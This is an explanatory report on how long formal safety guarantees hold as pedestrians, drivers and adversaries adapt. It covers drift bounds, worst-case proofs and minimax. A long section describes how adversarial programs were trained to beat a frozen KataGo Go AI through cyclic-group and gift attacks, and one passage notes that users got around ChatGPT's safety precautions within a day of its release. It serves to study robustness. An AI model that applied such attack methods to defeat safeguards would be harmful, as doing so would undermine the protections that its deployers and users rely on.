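# How long a formal safety guarantee lasts when other agents keep adapting

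## What does a formal safety guarantee promise, and what does it assume about others?

A formal safety guarantee is a proof, or a statistically derived bound, that a system will stay safe as long as stated conditions hold. Engineers use such guarantees when designing controllers for aircraft, drones and self-driving cars, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending the practice to advanced AI systems. Unlike testing, a proof covers every case that meets its conditions, including those nobody thought to try.

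Many of the conditions are physical, such as braking distance and sensor range. Others concern agents, meaning the people, companies or machines whose behaviour affects whether the system stays safe. Unlike the steel in a bridge, pedestrians notice a robot and may start to walk differently because of it. If they do, a condition about how pedestrians walk can become false even though the proof is still correct.

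The maker of a delivery robot, a wheeled box that carries restaurant food along city pavements, might want to prove that the robot will not run into anybody. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a study in which researchers walked alongside such robots, reports that people passively made room for them. Some people also touched the robots or fiddled with their antennas, and in one district pedestrians opened the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants.

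### The if-then form

A formal safety guarantee is a proof that, if assumptions A hold, property G holds over horizon T, either with certainty or with probability at least 1 − α.

For the robot, A might be that the brakes work, that the sensors detect everyone within ten metres, and that no pedestrian moves faster than a given speed. G might be that the robot never touches a person while it is moving. A proof of that G doesn't cover the food compartment. T might be one delivery trip. α is the failure probability that the maker accepts, so an α of 0.05 allows a violation in one trip out of twenty. A fleet that makes a thousand trips a day could average fifty trips with violations daily and still meet the guarantee.

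*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) proves a guarantee of this kind. Its planner keeps a robot or car safe throughout a fixed mission time, with at least the probability the user chose beforehand. The paper demonstrates the planner in a driving simulator, at an intersection full of pedestrians. The guarantee covers one mission, so anyone who relies on it for the next is claiming that the assumptions hold again.

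The if-then statement is a theorem, so if it is correct, it stays correct. Applying it requires a further claim, that this pavement satisfies assumption A this month. That claim can go out of date, and formal verification does not help establish it. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that verification can establish the absence of bugs in a model but "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic".

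Factories have long worked with this distinction. The standard ISO 13855 sets how far from a dangerous machine engineers must place a light curtain or similar safeguard. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, the calculation multiplies a person's approach speed by the time the whole system needs to respond, then adds supplements. The standard sets walking speed at 1,600 millimetres per second, so a system that takes half a second to stop the machine needs at least 800 millimetres before supplements. The abstract that ISO (2010) published for the previous edition calls the speed values time-tested and excludes running, jumping and falling from the guidance. A worker who sprints at the machine is therefore outside A, and his case does not refute the calculation.

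### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues use three components to produce a guarantee. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This evidence must be something others can check, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. For the robot, the world model describes wheels, pavement and pedestrians; the specification rules out moving contact with a person; and the verifier is the software that checks the proof.

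Their definition also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the system *and its environment* that bear on the specification. Where feasible, the model should over-approximate these effects, allowing for more behaviours than will actually occur. If pedestrians grow bolder because the robot always brakes for them, the model should include that change, since the robot caused it. The same paper notes that a car that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles, but that this inference might no longer hold once human drivers get used to autonomous cars and drive more aggressively around them.

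Nobody has a precise and readable model of human behaviour, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build one. They suggest listing possible behaviours for each person and having the verifier check the specification against all of them. They also warn that a designer's assumptions may hold only part of the time, so engineers should be able to monitor those assumptions while the system runs. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a fair reply, though an explicit assumption can become outdated as quickly as a hidden one. It is harder to judge whether the approach suits general-purpose AI, where the relevant surroundings may include most of society, than whether it suits a robot on a pavement.

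### Four ways to describe the other agents

A designer can assume that pedestrians follow *fixed policies*, where a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions from what it observes. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) made this assumption for a robot in a crowd. The human policy in their analysis is random and depends on the history of the encounter, so a person may pass on the left or the right and may respond to what the robot has just done. For their experiments, they learned the policy from recordings of pedestrians with no robot among them. A pedestrian with a fixed policy can step aside every time the robot approaches, but cannot decide after the twentieth encounter to stop stepping aside. A guarantee for one set of fixed policies is a *snapshot guarantee*.

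Another option is to assume only a *bounded set of behaviours*. Mitsch and colleagues let obstacles move in any way up to a known maximum speed, and proved their robot safe against every such movement. This *worst-case guarantee* holds even if others change their habits, as long as nobody exceeds the limit. It does not rule out every collision, because no robot can prevent a person from walking into it. The basic property, "passive safety", is that the robot is standing still during any collision with a moving obstacle. A passively safe robot may still stop where a cyclist has no room to avoid it. To exclude that, Mitsch and colleagues had to assume more about the others, including how hard they can brake and how quickly they react.

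A guarantee can also depend on a *contract*, a set of rules that all the agents agree to follow. In *Rules of the Road*, Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020) wrote a protocol for autonomous cars that decides who goes first and requires each car to keep enough distance to brake to a stop. They proved that no collisions occur in any traffic conditions, provided that all the cars follow the protocol. They criticise designs for individual vehicles that don't state how others are expected to behave, because such designs can't give a complete guarantee. Human road users can't be relied on to keep such a contract, so *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) makes a weaker assumption, that others will often but not always obey traffic law. On the pavement, two delivery companies could agree on rules for their robots, but pedestrians would not be part of that agreement.

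Finally, the designer can treat the other agents as a *sample of past data*. Lindemann and colleagues assume that recorded and future pedestrian walks come from the same probability distribution, and that the robot's actions do not alter that distribution. They make no further assumption about how pedestrians move. They then use conformal prediction, a method that turns past prediction errors into an error margin that holds with a chosen probability. In their view, the assumption about the robot's influence holds approximately when, for example, a self-driving car moves so conservatively that pedestrians have no reason to change their behaviour. They left a thorough treatment of other cases to later work.

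A teenager might discover that the robot always brakes and start stepping in front of it for fun. Under the fixed-policy description, A is then false. Under the sample description, A becomes false once the game changes the overall pattern of walking, which one teenager may not manage but a whole school might. The speed limit in the bounded-set description still holds, and so does the proof that rests on it, although the robot may deliver the food late. A contract between robot companies, which never protected the teenager, is also unaffected.

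### Why designers so often hold the others fixed

Fixed policies are extremely common because they simplify the mathematics, though they look like the least realistic of these descriptions. If every pedestrian follows a fixed rule, then for each situation and each action of the robot, every possible next situation has a fixed probability. The designer can average over the pedestrians' choices and treat them as part of the environment, like the kerbs and the weather. The robot is then the only decision-maker in random but stable surroundings, which mathematicians call a Markov decision process. Textbooks contain many algorithms for such problems, many with proofs.

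Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, proves that folding the others into the robot's problem is exact when their policies stay the same. The best plan in the folded problem is then the robot's best response to those particular others. The result extends to agents with a limited memory, provided that the description of the situation includes what they remember. If the robot cannot observe those memories, it faces a harder problem with hidden information. So a designer could in principle fold in a pedestrian who learns, but would have to model what the pedestrian has learned so far and how the learning proceeds.

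Without such a model, the reduction fails once the other agents learn, because the probabilities that the designer treated as fixed now change. Garrido-Merchán notes that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, then loses its convergence guarantee. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) already states that single-agent methods suffice against opponents that do not learn, but that their guarantees no longer hold against opponents that do.

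The habit persists partly because the alternatives have drawbacks. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* that planners which enforce safety against every permissible behaviour tend to be too cautious, while earlier planners that modelled interaction performed better but lacked guarantees. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) offer a less charitable explanation in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, arguing that mainstream AI research treats other agents as parts of the environment to predict, and so overlooks that they will respond to whatever it deploys. Their position paper generalises broadly, but its narrow point that other agents will respond agrees with the mathematics.

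### Where the change comes from

Some change, here called *outside drift*, would have happened without the robot. One of the districts described in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* had gained several office buildings over the previous five to ten years, and new offices change who is on the pavement at noon.

*Induced shift* occurs when the system's own policy changes how others behave. Trivedi and colleagues call it endogenous non-stationarity and trace it through people, institutions and algorithms. In response to the delivery robot, pedestrians might learn how it behaves, the city might rewrite its pavement rules, and a competitor might retune its own robots. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call the resulting circularity a chicken-and-egg problem. A car's plan depends on how far pedestrians may stray from their predicted paths, but the plan itself affects how far they stray. Recordings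 of people crossing in front of a slow car are little help in predicting what they will do when the car accelerates.

A safety measure can itself change how other agents behave. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, consider a designer who records interactions under an ordinary controller, computes a safety margin from the recordings, and installs a more careful controller that respects the margin. The other agents respond to the new controller, so the recordings no longer describe their behavior. According to Binny and Dixit, earlier methods of this type did not allow for changes in the other agents' policies.

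People adapted in this way in the user studies of *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), where a simulated autonomous car tried to influence human drivers, for instance to make them slow down. Over repeated interactions, online participants came to ignore the car's manoeuvres, and laboratory participants learned to anticipate and avoid them. The laboratory participants had first practised without autonomous cars until they consistently reached expert scores, so better driving skill is an unlikely explanation. Because the studies took place in simulation, where mistakes hurt nobody, they are better evidence that people adapt than of how fast they would do so on a real street.

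The remaining source is *the system's own learning*. If the maker updates the robot's software or lets the robot keep learning from its trips, the old proof applies to a controller that is no longer running. The new controller may also lead to a new induced shift. When the robot and the people around it keep changing in response to each other, the process is called *co-adaptation*.

These sources of change call for different precautions. A maker can detect much outside drift by measuring behaviour on the pavement again before launch, but this won't reveal how people will react to a robot they haven't met yet. The maker can prevent changes from the robot's own learning by freezing its software.

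### What "how long" can mean

The obvious way to measure how long a guarantee lasts is in calendar time, which suits changes that come from outside the system and is easy to write into a permit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a finite period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless someone has successfully verified it again. They also show how confidence falls with use when the chance that the world model is wrong has a known upper limit at each step. If that chance is at most one in a thousand on each of a delivery robot's trips, an otherwise sound proof supports at least 90 per cent confidence over a hundred trips, but only about 37 per cent over a thousand. The calculation requires the limit to hold on every trip, and pedestrians who are learning the robot's habits may push the chance above it.

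For induced shift, it makes more sense to count updates, the times when other agents revise their policies. The driving studies counted interactions, and a commuter who meets the robot twice a day reaches twenty in two weeks, while a tourist never does. The rate of updates also depends on the type of agent. Trivedi and colleagues note that AI developers can change a model's policy in days, while an organisation might need months, and new skills, laws and social norms take weeks to years. A guarantee that survives ten updates could last for years among institutions but a few weeks among competing AI systems.

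How long a guarantee lasts against somebody who wants the system to fail depends on their effort, meaning how many attempts they make and how much skill and computing power they use. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation before its release, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of the release. A large public can make a great many attempts in a day. A maker who declares a guarantee good for six months is therefore also guessing, even if they don't say so, how often others will change their behaviour in that time and how hard anyone will try to defeat the system.

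## How fast does a guarantee against fixed opponents weaken when they change?

A snapshot guarantee weakens gradually as other agents change. If pedestrians behave almost as they did when the delivery robot's maker computed the guarantee, the risk of a collision is almost the same. How much it can rise depends on how far the pedestrians' policies have moved, how many pedestrians the robot meets and how long its mission lasts.

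*Total variation distance* is a convenient measure of how far a policy has moved. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose a woman who meets the robot at a narrow spot used to pass it on the left half the time and on the right half the time. If she now passes on the left 53 per cent of the time, her policy there has moved by 0.03. A distance of 0 means nothing has changed, and a distance of 1 means she now does only things she never did before.

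### The drift bound

Suppose a robot's mission lasts H steps, and the robot meets n pedestrians who each choose an action at every step. The maker has proved that the probability of a violation is at most α while the pedestrians follow certain policies. Later, each pedestrian adopts a new policy that differs from the old one by at most δ in every possible situation. The software, brakes and pavement stay the same.

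Now imagine two missions side by side, one with the old policies and one with the new. Both start from the same position, and the same random numbers decide everything else that is uncertain, such as sensor noise. Mathematicians can draw a pedestrian's old and new actions together in such a way that the two differ with probability at most δ, a construction they call a maximal coupling. With n pedestrians, the chance that at least one pair of actions differs at a given step is at most n·δ. Over H steps, the chance that the two missions ever diverge is at most H·n·δ. Until they diverge they are identical, so a collision that happens only in the new mission requires a divergence first. Therefore:

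risk under the new policies ≤ α + H·n·δ

The argument assumes that the pedestrians randomise independently, given what has happened so far. Two friends who signal to each other count as one agent with a joint policy. The proof doesn't depend on why the policies change, so the bound covers both outside drift and induced shift, provided that someone can quantify δ.

Suppose a robot has a certified risk of 1 per cent and its maker will tolerate 5 per cent, which leaves four percentage points of slack. A mission has 50 steps and involves two pedestrians, and each pedestrian's policy drifts by at most 0.0001 a week. In the worst case, the weekly changes add up, so the bound rises by 50 × 2 × 0.0001, or one percentage point, every week, and the slack lasts four weeks. In general, the guaranteed lifetime in weeks is the slack divided by H × n × the drift per week, where H is the number of steps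 and n is the number of pedestrians.

With ten pedestrians instead of two, the same guarantee lasts less than six days. A better proof extends it surprisingly little. With two pedestrians, cutting the certified risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent increases the slack from 4 percentage points to 4.9, which adds about six days. Halving the length of the mission or the rate of drift would add four weeks.

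The drift of 0.0001 is invented, and a real figure would be hard to measure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that pedestrians take a particular new action less than once in 10,000 steps, observers would need to watch about 30,000 steps without seeing it. That is 300 of the 100-step missions described here, and the result applies only to an action the observers thought to look for.

### When the bound is nearly exact

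After the four weeks, the maker no longer has proof that the risk is below 5 per cent, though the risk itself may have hardly changed. If pedestrians have only shifted from passing on the left to passing on the right, collisions may be no more frequent than before, but the bound increases as if the whole shift were dangerous.

Sometimes the entire change in behaviour is dangerous, and the risk can then come close to the bound. Suppose that under the certified policies no pedestrian ever stepped out directly in front of the robot. Under the new policies each pedestrian does so with probability 0.0004 at every time step, and the robot can never stop in time. A mission has 100 such opportunities, so the chance that someone steps out at least once is 1 − 0.9996¹⁰⁰, or about 3.92 per cent. The bound on this added risk is 4 per cent. If the original 1 per cent risk has independent causes, the total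 risk is 4.88 per cent, against a bound of 5 per cent.

No proof that uses only H, n and δ can guarantee a much longer lifetime. To get one, the maker has to know more about the change, such as which actions are dangerous and whether those actions are becoming more common. Worst-case guarantees avoid the problem by allowing for every behaviour within a stated set from the start.

### A similar bound for self-driving cars

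Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, use bounds of the same family. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents one as a "worst-case safety certificate". The paper's method alternates between training an adversary and training a self-driving car, both in a simulator. The adversary learns to generate traffic that makes the car perform badly but stays close to a frozen model of ordinary traffic trained on driving logs. The car then learns to cope with the adversary's traffic.

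The certificate concerns the car's expected safety cost, a running total of penalties for events such as collisions. If that cost stays below a chosen limit in the adversary's traffic, then in real traffic it exceeds the limit by at most

√2 · γ · C / (1 − γ)² × √(average KL divergence)

Here C is the largest possible cost in one step, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is another measure of the difference between the distributions of the adversary's traffic and the traffic model.

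Like H·n·δ, this is a horizon multiplied by a distance. Here 1/(1 − γ) replaces H, and it is squared because a car can incur costs repeatedly, whereas a delivery mission either contains a violation or doesn't. With γ = 0.98 (a horizon of about 50 steps) and C = 1, an intermediate line of the proof multiplies the total variation distance by 4,900, while the drift bound multiplies n·δ by 50.

The last line of the proof replaces total variation with KL divergence, which is easier to control during training. But the KL divergence of the new behaviour from the old is infinite if the new behaviour includes anything that previously had probability zero. For the pedestrian who starts stepping in front of the wheels, this kind of KL bound therefore gives no limit, while the total variation bound still gives a limit of 5 per cent.

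A bigger gap is that the divergence in the formula measures the distance between two programs inside the training software, neither of which changes if human drivers become bolder next year. The proof assumes that the frozen traffic model closely approximates real traffic. To cover a change in drivers, the certificate would need another term for the distance between the traffic model and next year's traffic, which is the drift that H·n·δ accounts for. Despite its name, the certificate is therefore a snapshot guarantee in this report's terms.

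The training seems to reduce crashes. Averaged over five kinds of simulated traffic, four of them built to be difficult, cars trained this way crashed in 24 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for cars trained on replayed logs. But a certificate that starts from a crash rate near 24 per cent would be of little use to a regulator, however small the added term.

### When people switch instead of drifting

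All these bounds are useful only while the change is small. People who respond to incentives often change in one go.

Suppose that a pedestrian gains 1 unit of convenience by stepping out in front of the robot if it brakes, and loses 99 units if it doesn't. If he believes that the robot brakes with probability r, stepping out is worthwhile when r is above 0.99. At 0.989 his best response is always to wait, and at 0.991 it is always to step out, so a change of 0.002 in his belief moves his policy by a distance of δ = 1. With 50 steps and two such pedestrians, H·n·δ is 100. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound no longer rules anything out, and the guarantee may lapse at once.

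Real people respond less exactly, and economists often model them with a *logit response*, in which the probability of an action rises smoothly as it becomes more attractive. In a choice between two actions, a change of Δ in their relative value moves the policy by at most λ·Δ/4, where λ measures how sharply the person responds. A limit on how much incentives change therefore also limits δ. The limit is weak for anyone who responds sharply, and a program that always picks the highest-valued action responds as sharply as possible.

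People also don't all switch together. If each pedestrian the robot meets is a random member of the public, and a share f of the public has switched, the chance of meeting at least one switcher in a mission is at most n·f, so the added risk is also at most n·f, without the factor H. With two pedestrians and four percentage points of slack, the guarantee still holds if up to 2 per cent of the public change their behaviour completely.

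The worked example gave a lifetime of four weeks only because it assumed that pedestrians' behaviour drifts at a steady weekly rate. A popular video of the robot braking for everybody might persuade 2 per cent of a district's pedestrians to step out in front of it in one evening. In another district, where nobody gains anything by stepping out, the same guarantee could last for years. Before estimating how long a guarantee will last, a maker should ask how often the other agents reconsider their behaviour and what they would gain by changing it.

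### Do more capable systems provoke larger changes?

Trivedi and colleagues argue that more capable systems provoke more abrupt changes in other people's behaviour, which they call the self-undermining property. They define a *train-test-deploy gap* as a system's performance on historical data minus its performance once others have responded to it. A weak system may provoke only small responses, so the gap stays manageable. A more capable system exploits regularities in people's behaviour more thoroughly, which gives them a stronger reason to abandon that behaviour.

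A proposition in their appendix supports this. Improving a system affects its performance directly, with other agents held fixed, and indirectly, through how those agents respond. If the responses are harmful and strong enough, the indirect effect outweighs the direct one, and training that improves the system's score on old data worsens its performance in deployment.

The proposition is sound, but it doesn't establish the full claim. It assumes that other agents' responses hurt the deployer, but some responses help, as when pedestrians make room for a delivery robot. The proof also takes the strength of the responses as given instead of deriving it from capability. Finally, the proposition requires responses to vary smoothly, so it doesn't cover the sharp breaks that Trivedi and colleagues expect from the most capable systems.

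The claim can be right if pedestrians step out only when the robot brakes more than 99 per cent of the time. A robot that brakes 98 per cent of the time has no collisions of this type, because no pedestrian steps out in front of it. If the maker improves it to 99.5 per cent, both pedestrians in each mission step out, and about 1 per cent of missions end in a collision. At 99.99 per cent, collisions fall to about one mission in 5,000. Improving the robot therefore raises collisions as it crosses the threshold and lowers them after that, so the claim holds over part of the range.

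The example also assumes that people know how reliable the robot is. A robot that brakes 98 per cent of the time has a two-in-three chance of stopping correctly 20 times in a row, so it would seem perfect to many people.

Trivedi and colleagues document many cases in which people and programs adapt to a system. Tools for improving a website's search ranking adjust after each change to the ranking algorithm, and drivers change their habits when an insurer monitors them to set premiums. Testing the capability claim would require comparing how the same public responds to a weaker and a stronger system, and none of these cases includes that comparison.

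Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that predicting the responses and building them into the guarantee would solve the problem. Historical data contain no responses to a system that has never existed, people may respond to the prediction itself, and the number of combinations of agents and beliefs grows too quickly to model. The first reason is weaker for a delivery robot, which developers can pilot on a few streets, than for a system that millions of people start using in the same week.

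### Attacks on a frozen Go program

The most thorough measurements of what happens when one side stays fixed and the other adapts come from attacks on KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than humans. KataGo had no formal guarantee against any class of opponents, so the experiments measure how long *empirical robustness* lasts, meaning a good record against the opponents met so far.

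The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, limited to a set number of visits per move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze a copy of KataGo, the victim, and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary could submit any position to the victim's network and see the output, but had no access to its weights. It started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit the victim rather than imitate it.

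The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training it took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo with a rule that forbade it from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and trained a new adversary against the patched version. This adversary steered KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, called a *cyclic group*, and captured it before KataGo responded to the danger. Training the second adversary took less than 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation.

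Both adversaries lose to human amateurs. The cyclic attack also worked against other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out themselves. Keeping a system's weights secret therefore gives limited protection once somebody has found an attack on a similar system.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with cyclic groups. By May 2023 the change had worked against the original adversary. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a web page with the project's game records, lists 1,882 wins for KataGo in 2,000 games, even with the search switched off. But the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new network.

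*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later networks and added two new defences. One network defended in this way never lost to the original adversary, but after further training against that network, the adversary won 92 per cent of games. This training used 8 per cent as much computation as the defence. Another adversary learned a "gift" attack that doesn't involve a cyclic group. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones and then can't make the recapture it needs because a rule forbids repeating positions.

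For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained the victim against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. For the third, they tested whether KataGo failed to recognise large rings because its type of neural network processes the board through local patterns. They replaced that network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The transformer reached the level of top human players but still lost to a cyclic attack.

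| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | passing | no search | 99.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 network with passing rule | cyclic | 4,096 | 95.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 network | cyclic | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023 network | gift | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| December 2023 network | cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
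| May 2024 network | cyclic, trained further | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds | ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds | new adversary | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds | new adversary | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | cyclic, trained further | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

### How long the defences lasted

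The defences in the arms race usually lasted until the adversary's next update. Each victim quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against the adversary it had trained with, but the next adversary typically beat it. The adversaries of rounds five, six and eight did relatively poorly. Tseng and colleagues think these adversaries had got stuck, rather than that their victims were harder to beat, because the ninth adversary later beat all of the victims.

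The attacker usually needed only a fraction of the computation that the defender had used. The ninth adversary used 26 per cent of the computation that went into its victim, and the new adversary, which had never seen the intermediate victims, used less than 5 per cent. These shares somewhat overstate the attacker's advantage, because the victim's total includes all the computation KataGo used to learn Go in the first place. Within the arms race, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences. Blocking a known attack took little computation, but it gave little protection against the next variation, even when a human player could hardly see the difference.

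How many days an attacker needs depends on how many processors it has. The new adversary won more than 60 per cent of games at 256 visits after the equivalent of 500 days of computation on a single V100, a processor common in AI research. With 500 V100s, the same work might take little more than a day if it divided perfectly.

The cyclic attack is also an example of the jump that makes the drift bound useless. KataGo trained against copies of itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this gave it little reason to explore strange positions. An adversary that heads for a cyclic group in every game is far from those copies in total variation distance. Even if someone had proved a bound on KataGo's losses against its copies, adding H·n·δ would have made it too loose to be useful.

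The adversary in Go had two advantages. It always had a motive, because one player's win is the other's loss, whereas pedestrians have a strong interest in not being hit. It could also play as many practice games as its trainers could run against an opponent that never changed. Pedestrians gain this second advantage if a maker freezes the robot's software to keep the old proof applicable, because any curious teenager can then practise on a fixed target. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attacker is still learning, but a maker who relied on a proof would have to renew it after each update.

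### What Go adds to the argument about capability

More search makes KataGo stronger, so adversaries' win rates at different search budgets partly test the claim that capable systems fare worse when others adapt. Against the 2022 network, the cyclic adversary won 97 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 72 per cent at 10 million. Against the victim of the nine rounds, the new adversary's win rate fell sharply between 512 and 4,096 visits. With further training, its win rate at 4,096 visits levelled off at 4 per cent. *Iterated adversarial training*, another of the project's web pages, concludes that this victim is easy to attack until it uses a lot of search.

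Greater capability therefore reduced the damage in these experiments, which counts against a simple version of the claim, but it didn't remove the weakness. At 65,536 visits the ninth adversary still won 42 per cent of its games against the same victim, even though the victim is superhuman by a wide margin and amateurs can beat the adversary.

The Go results are only a partial check because the adversary gained as much by beating a weak victim as by beating a strong one, whereas Trivedi and colleagues argue that capable systems give others *more* reason to adapt. The results show how well an adaptation works once somebody attempts it. They don't show how many people would attempt it, and that number determines the share f in the bound for a changing public.

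### KataGo since 2024

The tests by Tseng and colleagues end with the network of May 2024, and KataGo has continued to train since then. In October 2025 its developers added an experimental memory for blind spots. If the program finds a good move it had overlooked when a user steps forward through a game, it is much more likely to consider that move when the user steps back. The feature is off by default and only helps with positions that somebody is already studying. KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), the release notes of May 2026, lists experimental support for training transformers. Going by the earlier experiment, a change of architecture alone is unlikely to fix the cyclic weakness, although Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would. The notes cover the program and not the networks, which are released separately, and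 they include no test against a newly trained adversary, so they don't show whether the 2026 networks would survive one.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked human player, beat KataGo in a different way in July 2026, winning a three-game match 2–1, according to the Korean newspaper report *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes the second game. Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had 20 seconds for each move. After losing the first game heavily, he chose an opening that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won by four and a half points.

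These games show how quickly an opponent can change. Shin replaced his plan after one loss, and nobody retrained KataGo between the games. They were ordinary Go with a head start, so they don't test the defences against cyclic attacks, and the handicap makes them poor evidence about KataGo's strength.

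## Which guarantees hold however the others adapt, and at what price?

The drift bound fails when people switch policies because it assumes one set of policies and adds a penalty for every departure from them. A worst-case guarantee holds equally for every behaviour in a given set. To get this guarantee, the robot's maker has to build in caution from the start, mostly by making the robot keep more distance and move more slowly.

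### The passive-safety proof

Mitsch and colleagues model a robot that makes a new decision at least once every ε seconds. It may always brake as hard as it can, and once it has stopped it may stay where it is. It may accelerate along a new curve only if every obstacle is farther away than

v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

Here v is the robot's speed, b is the deceleration its brakes can deliver, A is its maximum acceleration, and V is the maximum speed of any obstacle.

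The formula adds up the distances that the robot and a pedestrian cover in the worst case, when the robot starts accelerating just as the pedestrian turns and heads straight for it. The robot's braking distance is v²/2b. Braking takes v/b seconds, and in that time the pedestrian covers Vv/b. The last term covers the ε seconds before the robot can brake, during which the robot travels εv + Aε²/2 and the pedestrian travels εV. The A/b in the factor accounts for the extra ground both cover while the robot sheds the speed it gained during this delay.

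Suppose a delivery robot travels at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at up to 1 m/s² and makes a decision every tenth of a second. If nobody nearby moves faster than 1.5 m/s, a brisk walk, the terms come to 1 metre, 1.5 metres and 0.53 metres, so the robot needs 3.03 metres of clearance. If people may jog at 2.5 m/s, it needs 4.18 metres. The extra metre per second adds 1.15 metres because the robot can take 1.15 seconds to stop after a badly timed decision.

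The proof relies on an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that no later step can break. Here, the condition is that while the robot is moving, every obstacle is farther away than v²/2b + Vv/b. The robot starts at a standstill, when this distance is zero. While it brakes, the required distance shrinks exactly as fast as the robot and an oncoming pedestrian can close the gap. If it accelerates instead, the longer formula already includes enough distance for the condition to hold at the higher speed ε seconds later. The condition therefore holds after any number of decisions. Mitsch and colleagues checked the argument, including for curved paths, with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for machines that combine software with physical motion.

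This argument assumes nothing about how a pedestrian decides where to go. A refined version lets obstacles change course any number of times between two of the robot's decisions, and another version covers any number of obstacles with different top speeds. The guarantee has no failure probability that pedestrians could raise, and it does not expire after a set mission length. It stops holding if the brakes weaken below b, the computer takes longer than ε, or somebody moves faster than V.

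The maker gives up most of the safety property, since passive safety guarantees only that the robot is not moving when somebody hits it. The "friendly" version, which also leaves other people room to stop, adds τV + V²/2b₀ to the required distance, where τ is their reaction time and b₀ is how hard they can brake. For walkers who react within half a second and slow down at 2 m/s², the distance rises from 3.03 to 4.34 metres. But this version depends on people's reaction times, which get longer when they look at their phones.

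### Minimax: a guaranteed average

Some worst-case guarantees concern an average result. Suppose a patrol robot can watch one of two gates each night, and a thief tries one of them. If the robot is watching that gate, the owner loses nothing. Otherwise, the owner loses €3,000 at the east gate or €1,000 at the west gate. If the robot always watches the east gate, the owner loses €1,000 a night once the thief notices and switches to the west gate. If the robot instead chooses at random each night, watching the east gate with probability 3/4, the average loss is €750 a night whichever gate the thief tries, however long he has studied the robot.

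The thief also has a strategy that secures this figure. If he tries the east gate one night in four, at random, he takes €750 on average wherever the robot is. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game with two players, finitely many options and directly opposed interests has such a figure. Game theorists call it the *minimax value* and call such games *zero-sum*, because one player's gain is the other's loss. In symbols, if u(x, y) is one player's average payoff when that player follows strategy x and the opponent follows y, then

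max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y)

Learning cannot lower the guaranteed payoff, because that payoff is already the minimum over every strategy the opponent could learn. New options can lower it, for instance if the thief discovers a gap in the fence. The guarantee also requires the robot to keep each night's choice secret until the thief has made his own. In Go, the rules fix the options and an unbeatable strategy exists for one side or the other, but nobody has computed it. KataGo's losses to weak adversaries show that even a superhuman program can be far from it.

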